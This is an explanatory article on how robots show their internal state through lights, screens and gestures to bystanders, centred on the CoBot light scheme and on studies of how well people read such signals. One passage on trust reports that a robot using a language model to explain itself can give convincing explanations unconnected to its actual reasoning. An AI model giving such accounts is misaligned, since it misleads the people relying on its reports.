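# Robot status displays and the risks of trusting them

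## What is a robot's status display supposed to tell people?

A status display is any light, screen, face, sound or gesture that shows people a robot's internal state, or is meant to. The internal state is the set of values, set by software or learned, that determine what the robot does next. Factory machines commonly carry a simple display, a column of coloured lamps with red for a fault, amber for a warning and green for normal running. It is harder to convey the state of a robot that moves among the public, because the people around it have had no training and may have only a few seconds to look.

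Suppose a delivery robot has stopped halfway down a hospital corridor. A visitor cannot tell whether it is waiting for her to pass, blocked by the linen cart in front of it, or broken, because it would look the same to her in each case. If it is waiting, she should walk on. If it is blocked, she could move the cart. If it is broken, somebody should phone the people who run it.

Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport. Their paper, *Walking with Robots*, discusses the "halting problem" (unrelated to the one in computer science), in which a robot or driverless car stops for no visible reason and people nearby stop too, unsure whether it is giving way. A robot may stop because it cannot predict where people nearby will walk, or cannot find a path that keeps its distance from them. Driverless cars cause the same confusion on the road, and some designs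 add an external vehicle display (eHMI), a light or screen on the outside that signals to other road users.

Most research on what robots should communicate has not focused on bystanders such as hospital visitors. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and identified 172 separate messages from robots to people. Of these, 94 were for observers, whose main job is to supervise the robot, and only 23 were for bystanders, who share the robot's space but not its task. The difference is large, but the review does not cover all displays because it looked for messages connected with movement and left out automated vehicles.

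The law also focuses on operators. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, makers of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, have the machine tell operators "what it is going to do and why" in a comprehensible manner. The regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, which excludes hospital visitors.

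### What a display can report

Pascher and colleagues sort messages by purpose: announcing a motion, getting attention, reporting a state, or giving an instruction such as "press the lift button". For judging whether a display is true, it is more useful to sort messages by which fact about the robot someone would have to look up to check them, which gives six kinds.

The simplest kind of status display shows what the robot is currently doing. One example in the review by Pascher and colleagues is a small screen with text such as "stop" or "moving". People can often check such a display by looking at the robot.

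A display of the robot's next move is harder to check, because viewers can see whether it was right only after they have picked a path. Typical examples appear in *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021), which studied pedestrians' preferences among text, animated graphics and pairs of lights on the front of a small sidewalk robot. Each display was meant to show whether the robot would keep going, stop or turn.

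Status displays usually show faults in red. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) used a wheeled robot whose light strip pulsed red once a second to mean "error". In a second version, a small humanoid figure mounted on the same base shook its head, crossed its arms and played the words "Error, something went wrong".

A confidence display shows how sure the robot is. Many designs use a percentage. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a robot styled like a sidewalk delivery machine, with binocular-like lenses that flipped open when it supposedly met something it could not interpret. A passer-by who bent down to look saw the scene from the robot's viewpoint, with the doubtful object coloured in, a line of text about the problem and a request for help.

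A display can also show emotion, for example with a screen face that smiles after a delivery. Emotion is the hardest kind of status to define, because it is not obvious which value inside the robot a smile represents. A display's name also doesn't establish that it shows emotion. The product page for 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid robot for the home, lists "Emotive Ear Rings" but describes them as communicating things like battery and attention.

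The same ears are an example of the last kind of display, which shows who is in control. NEO does some chores with its own software, and for tasks the software can't handle, a 1X employee can take over remotely and see through the robot's cameras. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the ears light up blue when an employee takes over.

People are bad at working out who is controlling a robot unless they are told. In an experiment reported in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026), 9,341 people in six countries each watched twelve robot videos and judged whether a human was operating the robot remotely. Viewers who got no extra information were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right less often about robots that ran without a remote operator (44.6%) than about remotely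 operated ones (64.7%), so the more common error was to think a robot had a remote operator when it didn't.

More surprisingly, written disclosures of remote operation raised overall accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. People evidently do not always take in a label, even when it is true. However, the participants were strangers watching clips, whereas a NEO owner who has booked a remote session through an app already has good reason to expect a remote operator.

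### From the robot to the viewer

Five steps connect the robot's actual situation to what the visitor believes about it, and each can fail in a different way.

1. The true condition, such as a cart standing in the robot's path. It can change before the display catches up, or be two things at once, as when a blocked robot also has a failing battery.
2. The robot's estimate of that condition, which it computes from its sensors. The estimate can be wrong: Yu and colleagues give the case of a puddle with leaves in it, whose reflections are hard for computer vision to interpret.
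3. The rule that maps the estimate to a signal. The rule can be ambiguous, and in the study by Schreiter and colleagues a red pulse stood both for an internal error and for a blocked path.
4. The hardware that emits the signal. A lamp can burn out, or work as specified and still be useless to some viewers: in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, some low-vision participants could not see their robots' indicator lights because the lights were too small and dim.
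5. The viewer's reading. People can see a signal perfectly well and take it to mean something else, or nothing. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in a mock hallway where a robot used LED turn signals to show which way it would go. Participants could not understand the signals, which therefore did nothing to keep person and robot out of each other's way.

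Small chances of failure add up along such a chain. If each of the five links held 95% of the time and failed independently, all five would hold only about 77% of the time.

The mapping rule also depends on conventions that differ from place to place. Blue on a factory lamp often means an operator is requesting outside help, such as materials or maintenance, while blue on NEO means a stranger is looking through the cameras. Somebody who knows one meaning will not guess the other. Schreiter and colleagues note that current industrial standards offer little guidance on how to turn the required information into signals people can read.

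For a robot with hand-written software, an engineer can usually trace a signal back along this chain. The program has a variable with a name like "path blocked", one line of code sets it, and another line switches on the lamp. This is harder with a learned controller, a neural network that engineers trained, rather than programmed by hand, to turn sensor input into actions. NEO's chore software, which 1X calls Redwood AI, is a learned controller.

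One common way to train such a controller is imitation learning. A person demonstrates the task, perhaps by guiding the robot's arm through it, and the network learns to map the situations in the demonstrations to the actions the person took. This method is attractive because the network can handle situations that nobody demonstrated. However, *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a resulting gap between what the robot has learned and what its human teacher thinks it has learned. The network may stop reliably in front of carts without containing any single value that stands for "blocked", which leaves the designer of a status lamp with no obvious signal to connect it to.

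### Legibility, faithfulness and trust

Legibility is how often people correctly read what a display is meant to convey. (Other researchers use the word for movement, and call a robot's motion legible if an onlooker can quickly infer its goal.) Schreiter and colleagues measured it by showing people a signal, asking what the robot had communicated, and dividing the number of correct answers by the total. The researchers had fixed the correct answers beforehand according to what the designers intended, so the score did not measure whether the signal matched the robot's real condition.

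Such a score also depends on the answers participants could choose from. The list in this study included "error" but had no option for a blocked path. When the robot stood in front of an obstacle and pulsed red, 77% of participants chose "error", and the researchers counted that as correct. It may well be the best answer on the list, but the result doesn't show whether anyone could tell a blocked robot from a broken one, which the visitor in the corridor needs to know.

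Faithfulness is how closely a display matches the internal state it is said to show. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, but a faithful display can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a robot's vision software mistakes a reflection in a puddle for a hole, and its screen reads "hole ahead". The display is easy to read, and it is faithful because it matches what the software computed, but there is no hole. A better screen would not help, because the error is in the robot's estimate.

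A display can be legible and still be false. In the same study by Schreiter and colleagues, 91% of participants recognised the error message from the humanoid figure and 77% recognised it from the red lights alone. But the robot had no error. An experimenter had triggered the signal by remote control, so everyone who read the display correctly came away believing something untrue about the robot.

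This was deliberate. The researchers were running a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls the robot or its display while participants believe the behaviour is the robot's own. The method is popular because it lets a team test a display before anyone has built the software behind it. It also gives every participant the same event at the same moment, which a real fault would not do.

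Yu and colleagues used it outdoors, over nine days in three places. They drove their robot with a gamepad and staged its uncertainty in front of ambiguous obstacles. They also gave the robot a false status display, an "on delivery" sign, so that passers-by would not take it for a research prototype.

A Wizard-of-Oz study cannot measure faithfulness, because a person operates the signal and there is no matching internal state to compare it with. A good result shows that people would understand the display if it were accurate. Testing whether a finished robot would light the lamp at the right times requires a robot that generates its own signals.

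Trust calibration means matching how much people rely on a robot to how reliable it is. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is in the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot. Overtrust is relying on a robot or its display more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust is relying on it less.

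Suppose the corridor robot has a "waiting" light that is right on 95 stops out of 100. A porter trusts the light about the right amount if they walk on when it is lit, but take a second look if the robot is still there ten minutes later. A porter who passes the robot all afternoon without checking it, because the light is on, trusts the light too much. A nurse who phones maintenance at every stop trusts it too little.

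A status display that is easy to understand can make overtrust worse. People who see a vague blinking light look for other evidence, and they may notice the cart. A clear sign that reads "waiting" gives them no reason to look, so if it is false the mistake lasts longer. Speech adds to the problem. Mazzola and colleagues warn that when a robot uses a large language model to explain its behaviour, the explanation can be convincing without reflecting the robot's internal reasoning. If the robot in the corridor answers "I'm waiting for you to go past" in a pleasant voice, almost everyone will understand it, even if the sentence has no connection to the software that stopped the wheels.

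## How is a robot's internal state turned into a light signal?

*Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) describes every step between a value in a robot's software and a light on its body. The robot, CoBot, is a wheeled service robot at Carnegie Mellon University that carries objects between offices, escorts visitors and travels between floors. It can't press buttons, so at a lift it has to stop and ask a passer-by to press them.

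CoBot already had a voice and a screen, but both work badly on a robot that covers long distances. A spoken request is over in seconds, and nobody can read a screen from the far end of a corridor. A light stays on, and people can see it from far away. But a strip of coloured light conveys far less than a sentence, so the designer has to decide what to leave out.

### From variables to features

The scheme starts with robot variables, which are values that the software updates while the robot runs. Baraka and Veloso list 17 of them. Some describe the job, such as the type of service, the current task and the planned route. Others describe its progress, such as the robot's location, its speed, and whether something blocks the path and for how long. Others describe the condition of the machine, such as the battery level and the status of each sensor.

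Few of these numbers would mean much to a passer-by. The next step therefore combines them into state features, which are logical expressions that are either true or false. CoBot counts as "blocked by an obstacle" when

$$(\text{path-blocked} = \text{True}) \wedge (\text{task} = \text{navigate})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Both halves have to hold, so the feature is false while CoBot stands at a lift asking for help, whatever is in front of it.

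The rule for "turning" looks ahead. CoBot's planned route is a list of points, and the feature is true when

$$d < d_{th} \quad \text{and} \quad |\alpha| > \alpha_{th}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the next point on the route and $\alpha$ is the angle by which the route bends there. The threshold $d_{th}$ sets how early the signal starts, and $\alpha_{th}$ keeps the robot from signalling at every slight bend. With thresholds of, say, 2 metres and 30 degrees, a robot would signal 1.5 metres from a right-angled corner, but not 5 metres from it or when approaching a 10-degree bend.

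The rule uses only the robot's location and plan, so the light shows a planned turn without confirming that the wheels follow the plan. The rule also does not check speed, so if somebody blocks CoBot just short of a corner, "turning" stays true for as long as the robot stands there.

Baraka and Veloso define ten features, and define the robot's state at any moment as the set of features that are true then.

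### From features to light

A true-or-false feature leaves out useful detail, such as how long the robot has been stuck. Baraka and Veloso therefore pair each feature with any quantities that should change how the signal looks, for example ⟨blocked by an obstacle, block-time⟩. They then group the pairs into classes and use the same kind of light for every pair in a class.

| Feature | When it is true | Paired quantity | Class |
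|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by an obstacle | Path blocked during a "navigate" task | Seconds blocked | Interrupted |
| Interrupted by user | Somebody has paused a task on the touch screen | Seconds paused | Interrupted |
| Stopped because of faulty component | A sensor, an actuator or the software has failed | Severity, e.g. from 1 to 5 | Interrupted |
| Asking for help at an elevator | "Ask" task at a lift | None | Waiting for human input |
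| Waiting for object loading | "Ask" task at the start of a delivery | None | Waiting for human input |
| Waiting for dismissal | "Ask" task at the end of the job | None | Waiting for human input |
| Escorting | "Navigate" task during an escort | Share of route covered | Progressing |
| Charging | Connected to power | Battery level | Progressing |

The other two features, "navigating" and "turning", belong to none of the three classes. CoBot shows turns on a second light strip around its base. The left or right part of this strip lights up before a turn, and the rest is green at slow speed, orange at medium speed and red at fast speed. This clashes with the body strip, where red means that something has stopped the robot.

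The last step is to define the light itself. Each small lamp (LED) in a strip has a red, a green and a blue channel, and an animation sets the brightness of every channel at every moment, from 0 to 100%. In principle each channel could follow any curve, but Baraka and Veloso limit the choice to six shapes: a blink, a linear fade in and out, a smoother fade, an irregular blink, a sudden change and a slow change.

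An animation is a short record with the name of a shape, its parameters, and the first and last LED it applies to. Several records can share a strip as long as together they cover every LED exactly once. For example, a progress bar can use one record for the lit part and another for the background.

The simplest shape is the blink. For each colour channel its brightness is

$$\text{rect}(t) = \begin{cases} I_{\max} & 0 \le t < DT \\ I_{\min} & DT \le t < T \end{cases}$$

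and the pattern repeats every $T$ seconds. $I_{\max}$ and $I_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest brightness, and $D$ is the fraction of each cycle that the light spends at its highest. With $T = 2$ seconds and $D = 0.5$, the lamp is on for one second and off for one second. Since each channel has its own maximum and minimum, the same formula can also make a strip alternate between two colours.

The feature determines the shape and its default parameters, and the paired quantity can then adjust those parameters. A program on CoBot's main computer works out the shape and parameters and sends them to a microcontroller, a small separate computer that controls the light strip.

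### A blocked robot, step by step

Suppose CoBot is carrying a mug of coffee to an office. Somebody stops in a narrow corridor to read a message and blocks the robot for 40 seconds.

1. The variables now include service = transport, task = navigate, path-blocked = True and block-time = 40.
2. Two features are true, "navigating" and "blocked by an obstacle". The second has priority on the body strip.
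3. The program pairs this feature with its quantity, which gives ⟨blocked by an obstacle, 40⟩.
4. The pair belongs to the class "interrupted during task execution".
5. The animation for a blocked robot is a red fade that Baraka and Veloso call "push", because it is meant to look like repeated pushing against an obstacle. It has a period of 1.5 seconds and $D = 0.25$, which for a fade is the share of the cycle spent getting brighter. All 91 LEDs on the body brighten for 0.375 seconds and dim for 1.125 seconds, over and over.

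This animation has a fixed period, so it looks the same after 40 seconds of blockage as after four. Baraka and Veloso suggest that the signal could become more noticeable the longer the blockage lasts, but the version they settled on doesn't do this. A designer could add this effect by shortening the period steadily from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds over the first minute, so that after 40 seconds the strip would pulse about every 0.83 seconds. If CoBot stays blocked for more than a few minutes, it emails its developers.

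When the person blocking the robot steps aside, the strip may keep showing red for up to a second and a half, because the microcontroller picks up a new animation only at the start of a cycle. Baraka and Veloso assume that the robot's state changes more slowly than this, which is reasonable for a blocked corridor but would not be for a robot weaving through a crowd.

### When several features are true

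Several features of a robot's state are often true at once. If somebody steps in front of CoBot while it is escorting a visitor, "escorting" and "blocked" are both true, but one light strip cannot easily show a progress bar and a red pulse together.

When several features are true at once, the scheme uses a preference function, which takes the set of true features and returns the one to display. Ten features can form 1,024 sets, though many can never occur. Ranking the features once and always showing the highest-ranked true one is much simpler than choosing a feature for each set. In Baraka and Veloso's example, "blocked" comes first, "asking for help at an elevator" second and "escorting" third.

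*Expressive Lights for Revealing Mobile Service Robot State* (Baraka, Paiva and Veloso, 2015), the first publication on CoBot's lights, contains the same ranking as program code. The program first checks whether something blocks the path. If nothing does, it checks whether the robot is waiting at a lift, and only after that whether it is escorting someone.

The order makes sense because the escort cannot continue until the obstacle moves or somebody presses the lift button. But the visitor loses the progress bar whenever the robot gets stuck, which is when she is most likely to wonder how long the trip will take. A second light strip eases the problem. Each strip has its own preference function, so CoBot can signal a turn on its base while its body shows something else.

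### Choosing the animations

The scheme so far does not specify colours or patterns, such as red for a blocked robot. To choose them, the researchers ran a video survey, first with eight CoBot developers and then with 30 more people. All 38 worked or studied in robotics, design or engineering. They read a full description of three situations and watched CoBot show three candidate patterns for each, at three speeds. They picked the best pattern and speed, and separately the best colour.

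For a robot waiting for help at a lift, participants most often chose a "siren" pattern, and 64% of those who chose it wanted the slowest version, with a two-second period. The most popular colour was soft blue (39%). For a blocked robot, they most often chose the "push" pattern and the colour red (53%). For an escort, they preferred a bar that fills from the bottom up, and the most popular colours were red turning to green (27%).

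The votes were more decisive in some cases than in others. If people had picked patterns at random, results as uneven as those for the progress bar would turn up about once in a million surveys. For the blocked robot, the figure is about 9 in 100, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although Baraka and Veloso describe all three results as strongly non-uniform. The final design uses a 1.5-second period for "push", even though only 27% of those who voted for that pattern preferred that speed, while 40% wanted one second and 33% half a second.

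CoBot's progress bar was originally bright green on a red background, but the team changed the red to a faint dark blue after deployment. By then, red had come to mean "blocked", and people were confused to see it on a robot that was escorting somebody without trouble. Red and green are also the colours that colour-blind people most often confuse.

The survey could not have revealed the first of these problems, because participants judged each situation separately. A colour can be the best choice for each message on its own and still fail as part of a set. The participants were also informed experts judging which signal seemed suitable, so their answers did not show whether a stranger would understand it. The team tested that later, and also tried the lights on passers-by at a lift.

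### What grouping loses

An obstacle, a user's interruption and a faulty part all belong to one class, so a single kind of light covers all three. Baraka and Veloso chose this deliberately because they think it matters more to show that the robot has been interrupted than to show why, and a screen or a voice can add the reason. They also note that adding more signals makes each one harder to read. The 2015 paper describes the same trade-off between how much a strip can show and how well people understand it.

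Grouping states into classes loses information, but the amount differs between classes. The "progressing" class shows the same bar for an escort that is 60% complete and a battery that is 60% full. Few people would confuse the two, because the robot is leading somebody down a corridor in one case and standing at a charger in the other. The "waiting" class covers three different requests (press the lift button, put the object in the basket, press "Done" on the screen), and people can usually tell which one applies from the robot's location.

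A robot's location is much less helpful for explaining an interruption. As with the stopped robot in the hospital corridor, an onlooker often can't tell whether the robot's path is blocked, a part is broken, or it is paused and should be left alone. Sometimes even the obstacle is hard to spot. In one of the videos made for the researchers' later study, CoBot steers around a person and then stops because it treats a plant's branch as an obstacle. Someone watching from a distance would see a robot pulsing red in front of a pot plant and could easily conclude that it was broken.

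The paired quantities don't help a viewer tell the causes apart. Even if the light did pulse faster as the number rose, a fast pulse could mean a long blockage, a long pause or a serious fault. Training wouldn't enable a viewer to identify the cause from the light, because that information is lost before the signal reaches the strip. The red pulse that Schreiter and colleagues used for both errors and obstacles has the same limitation.

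A simple remedy would be to split only this class. For example, the red pulse could still indicate an obstacle, while a steady red light indicated a fault. This adds one signal and lets bystanders tell whether they should move or call an engineer, which is probably the distinction they need most.

### An error in the fault rule

Baraka and Veloso's rule for detecting faults in the robot CoBot is wrong as printed. CoBot's software keeps a status value for each sensor, for each actuator (a part that produces movement, such as a motor) and for the software itself, with 1 meaning normal and 0 meaning faulty. The rule makes the feature "stopped because of faulty component" true if any status is 1, so it would be true whenever any of them is working normally.

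If a robot's three sensors all work, its list of sensor statuses is (1, 1, 1), and the rule wrongly reports a fault because the list contains a 1. If the second sensor fails, the list becomes (1, 0, 1), and the rule still reports a fault, but because of the 1s rather than the 0. The feature would be false only if every sensor, every actuator and the software had failed at once. The correct rule is to report a fault when any status is 0.

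The error also appears in an earlier text, Baraka's (2016) master's thesis *Effective Non-Verbal Communication for Mobile Robots using Expressive Lights*, which gives the same rule with the same meaning of 0 and 1. It is probably a mistake in the write-up and not a bug in the robot, because the lights ran on one CoBot for more than a year and its developers would surely have noticed if it constantly detected a fault. The control program published in 2015 also doesn't check for faults at all.

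A second rule seems to have the opposite problem because, read literally, it can never be true during the task it describes. Baraka and Veloso classify waiting for dismissal as a "wait" task, but their rule for the feature "waiting for dismissal" requires the task to be "ask".

This kind of mistake is more dangerous in a real robot. If a rule can never be true, the robot never shows that signal, and nobody has a reason to notice that it's missing, whereas a fault light that never goes out is obvious on the first day. User studies are unlikely to help, because they test the signals that do appear. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the rules, or deliberately create each condition and check that the right light comes on.

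### Colour codes and safety standards

Designers of factory machines can follow international rules for indicator colours, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published for decades. *Colours of indicator lights and push-buttons* (IEC, 1984) was an early edition of the standard IEC 60073. The 2002 edition sets general rules for assigning meanings to visual, acoustic and tactile signals. A related standard for machinery, IEC 61310-1 (IEC, 2007), specifies colours, signs and warnings for hazards, as well as ways of coding the signals on indicators and controls.

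In the usual factory code of red, amber and green lights, red or amber generally means an operator has to step in, but each system's designer decides which conditions trigger each colour.

The main safety standard for robots is ISO 10218. Its revised first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), replaces the 2011 edition. The design requirements include a clause on status indication and warning devices, and the section on information for users includes one on signals and warning devices. The European edition links the design clause to the legal requirements for information and warning devices on machinery. ISO's list of the main changes since 2011 includes operating modes, cybersecurity and a test of how hard a robot can press on a person, but not indicators.

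ISO's robot safety standard builds on the general colour rules in IEC 60073 and IEC 61310-1. *Robotics — Safety Requirements* (2024), a Bureau of Indian Standards draft that adopts the ISO text for India, lists both among its references.

These rules still leave manufacturers a lot of choice, and two makers of robot arms use different color codes. According to Universal Robots' *Light Ring*, a page of the company's manual, the ring at the base of its arm is green when the arm runs automatically, blue in manual mode, yellow for most kinds of stop and red for an emergency stop. Doosan Robotics' *Status and Flange LED Color for Each Mode* lists white for automatic running in an ordinary work area and green for automatic running in a "collaborative" one. A technician who moves from Universal Robots to Doosan has to learn that a white light can also mean the arm is running.

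The light ring on the Universal Robots arm can also look the same in different states. It goes dark when the arm has no power, which can happen for reasons such as a fault or the system being switched off, according to the manual. Customers can also change the ring's colours or turn it off, so a worker can't be sure what the light means even on a familiar model.

ISO 10218-1 does not cover CoBot or the delivery robot in the hospital corridor. The standard applies to industrial workplaces that are closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes service robots in public places, healthcare robots, and the hazards of mounting a robot arm on a moving platform.

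Without a standard for such robots, people will interpret their lights using the codes they already know. CoBot's soft blue "siren" happens to match the factory convention in which blue is a request for help, but its red pulse fits less well. A factory worker who met CoBot in a corridor would probably take the red light for a breakdown and wait for an engineer, when she only needed to step out of its way.

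## Do people read the signals correctly?

The experts who chose CoBot's light patterns knew what each pattern was for. Baraka and Veloso showed 42 people nine videos of the robot, filmed from a distance, to see whether strangers could work it out. Only five of the 42 had ever worked with robots. Half the participants saw CoBot with its lights on, and the other half saw the same scenes with the lights off. After each video, they picked one of four explanations for the robot's behaviour and rated their confidence.

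The scenes were deliberately ambiguous, with no speech and nothing legible on the robot's screen. In one, a person takes a coffee from CoBot's basket and the robot stands still. Viewers had to decide whether it was waiting for the person to confirm that the job was over (the correct answer), had nothing to do, was low on battery, or was trying to get through a door that was too narrow.

Across nine videos, people who saw the lights chose the right explanation 75.7% of the time, against 56.1% for people who didn't. Guessing would have scored 25%, so viewers worked out a good deal from the scene alone. The benefit of the lights didn't differ reliably between scenes, even though the researchers had designed each pattern for only one situation and reused it for two others.

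How much these scores mean depends on the wrong answers viewers could choose. When a person stood in CoBot's way, the three wrong explanations were that the robot recognised the person, needed the person's help, or was inviting the person to use its services. None of them mentioned a fault, so viewers did not have to distinguish a blocked robot from a faulty one.

The lights made people more accurate but did not reliably make them more confident. Baraka and Veloso write that confidence was slightly higher with the lights on, but the averages they print (2.9 out of 5 with lights, 3.17 without) show the opposite. The difference was small enough to be chance. Baraka and Veloso suggest that people had nothing to compare their confidence with, since each person saw only one version of the robot.

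Confidence matters because a person who misreads a robot but feels unsure will probably wait and look again. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* that people can be fairly confident with almost no information. They showed 210 people videos of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and asked them to choose what it would do next from six possible answers.

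| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | Not given |
| Speech | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text on the robot | 88% | Above 5.5 |

With no signal, people did about as badly as blind guessing (17%), yet rated their confidence above the middle of the scale. When the robot moved its body, their accuracy tripled but their confidence fell. Perhaps the leaning and crouching made them realise there was something to interpret.

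Text and speech had an advantage in this test. A sign reading "TURNING LEFT" nearly repeats one of the answers, and the researchers enlarged the display in the videos so everyone could see it. Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may overstate how well explicit signals work.

### The lift experiment

To test whether the lights change what people do, and not only how they answer a survey, Baraka and Veloso put CoBot in front of a lift and counted how many passers-by pressed the button for it. The robot's screen always showed a written request for help. For half of the 60 people, the lights also showed the slow blue "siren", and for the other half they were off. 56.7% of people helped when the lights were on (17 of 30), compared with 23.3% when they were off (7 of 30).

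This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that people understood the light. The request was on the screen in both conditions, so the siren may have just made more people look at the robot and read the request. Baraka and Veloso think that both understanding and attention played a part. A third condition could separate the two by using a light that is just as noticeable but has the wrong meaning, such as the red pulse for a blocked path. If people helped just as often with that light, the meaning of the blue siren would hardly matter.

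The effect also varied a lot between the three floors in the experiment. On one floor, 7 of 10 people helped with the lights on and 1 of 10 with them off. On the other two floors combined, 10 of 20 helped with the lights on and 6 of 20 with them off, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers mention familiarity with the robot, the layout of the lift area and the time of day as possible reasons for the variation.

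### From online videos to a museum

Most of this evidence comes from people watching a screen. Schreiter and colleagues ran the same test online with 97 people and in person with 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Their wheeled robot communicated five messages (idle, attention, turning, error and obstacle) using either its light strip or the small humanoid mounted on top.

The average legibility score was 0.65 online and only 0.35 in the museum. Participants also found the signals harder to interpret in person. Legibility fell more for the light strip than for the humanoid, although the green "idle" light remained legible. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles as likely causes.

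The museum was still an easier setting than a hospital corridor. The researchers screened off the area, played a sound at the start and end of each message, and told visitors that they were comparing ways for a robot to communicate. A hospital visitor looking for a ward gets none of this help, so she might well read the signals less accurately.

The scores for individual messages, which combine the online and museum answers, show where the light strip failed:

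| Message | Light strip | Correct | Humanoid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Red pulse | 77% | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and announces an error | 91% |
| Attention | Fast white pulse | 39% | Waves and asks for assistance | 85% |
| Turning | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | 33% | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 77% |
| Obstacle | Red pulse | 77% | Points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it | 54% |

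These figures don't quite fit the overall scores. The humanoid would average about 0.61 over the five messages even if nobody had recognised its "idle" pose, but Schreiter and colleagues give its overall score as 0.55. Legibility almost certainly fell in the museum, but the size of the fall is less certain than the two averages suggest.

The obstacle row is misleading for a different reason. The humanoid told people that the way was blocked and asked them to clear it, which is hard to misunderstand. But the possible answers didn't include a blocked path, so even people who understood had to pick something else. The 54% is the share who picked "error", and it doesn't show that a red light explains an obstacle better than a spoken sentence does.

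It is also unclear which part of the humanoid's performance helped. The researchers removed its speech only for the obstacle message, and the share of people who chose "error" fell from 54% to 28%. For the other messages, we don't know how well a loudspeaker alone would have worked.

### Why red works and turn signals don't

Schreiter and colleagues attribute the red light's success to convention. People learn from childhood, through traffic lights and household electronics, that red means a warning or a failure. The meaning is also simple, because a viewer only has to conclude that something is wrong, whichever side of the robot they see.

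Red is much less useful for showing what is wrong. Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, reviewed ten experiments with lights on robots. They found red used for "blocked", "error" and "not seeking interaction", often with the same kind of blinking. In one of these experiments, by Song and Yamada (2018), people watched a cleaning robot blink red quickly. Some thought it had an error, while others thought it was warning someone or patrolling. None of the ten studies tested what happens when several of these states apply at once.

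The review found that robots usually use green to show they want interaction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Riener and colleagues counted CoBot as one of the three green robots because of its green progress bar, but CoBot asks for help with a blue light.

Colour seems to matter more than rhythm for showing an error. In an experiment by Cha and colleagues (2020), red and orange conveyed an error better than blue or green did, while the pattern and speed of the blinking made no reliable difference. Relying on colour is a problem for people who can't see the colours well. Riener and colleagues cite estimates that about 8% of white men and up to 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men have a red-green colour deficiency. They also note that red has more positive associations in Chinese culture.

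Turn signals are just as familiar as red lights, but people understood them less well. On a road, lanes and traffic rules help people interpret an indicator, and every driver knows that it refers to the car it is on. Schreiter and colleagues think that the signal is less clear without this context. Two thirds of people failed their question about it, even though they only had to answer that the robot "announced to turn", without saying which way.

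Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), the team whose turn signals had confused people in a mock hallway, studied the problem in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*. They fitted a service robot at the University of Texas at Austin with yellow lights that blinked on the side it was about to move towards, and expected people to understand them immediately. But according to the slides for a talk by Fernandez and colleagues, only half of the 13 people in a pilot study read the light as a turn signal. The other half thought it showed which way they should go themselves.

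These two readings lead to opposite moves. Suppose the robot approaches a woman and blinks on its left, which is her right. If she takes the light as a turn signal, she steps to her left and they pass each other. If she takes it as an instruction, she steps to her right, into the robot's path.

### Learning a signal from one demonstration

The pilot study gave the team an idea for teaching the signal without a manual or training session. They had the robot change lanes once at the far end of the corridor, where the person could see it but didn't yet have to react. They called this a passive demonstration.

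To test it, the researchers built a corridor from office partitions, 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide. The robot's software divided the corridor into three overlapping lanes. A participant started at one end and the robot at the other, both in the middle lane. In the conditions with lights, the robot's lights began to blink when the person was 7 metres away. At 2.75 metres the robot changed lanes, and at 1 metre it stopped if the person was still in its way.

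The researchers designed the test so that participants had to understand the light to get past the robot smoothly. People in the pilot study tended to step to their own right, so the robot always moved to its left, into the same lane. It also changed lanes so late that anyone who waited to see where it went would have almost no time to react. The team counted a conflict if either the robot or the person had to stop, or if the person had to swerve at the last moment.

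The analysis covered 40 people, ten in each condition:

| | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No light | 10 of 10 had a conflict | 7 of 10 |
| Light | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The light barely helped people who had never seen it in action, but after one demonstration most of them got past the robot without trouble. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a survey answer, because nobody gave participants a list of possible meanings.

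Fernandez and colleagues point out that a robot giving a demonstration changes lanes twice, and that this curvier path might itself affect how people react. This could explain why conflicts fell from ten to seven when there was a demonstration but no light. It can't easily explain the further fall from seven to two, because the robot made the same two lane changes in both of those conditions.

The groups were small, and most participants were young men from a university where similar robots roam the computer science building. The light was also already familiar from other settings. The researchers leave open whether one demonstration would be enough for a completely new signal, such as an abstract pattern on a robot arm.

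*Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up experiment in which the light again failed without a demonstration, and all 11 people who met it had a conflict. The robot gave them less warning than before, because it started to blink at 4 metres instead of 7. An animated head on a screen, which turned towards the robot's intended lane, did better under the same conditions, with conflicts in 8 of 16 passes.

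Hart and colleagues also explain why demonstrations are hard to use outside the laboratory. The robot has to recognise that it is meeting somebody new and show them the signal before the signal matters. A hospital robot that comes round a corner and finds a visitor 3 metres away has no chance to do this.

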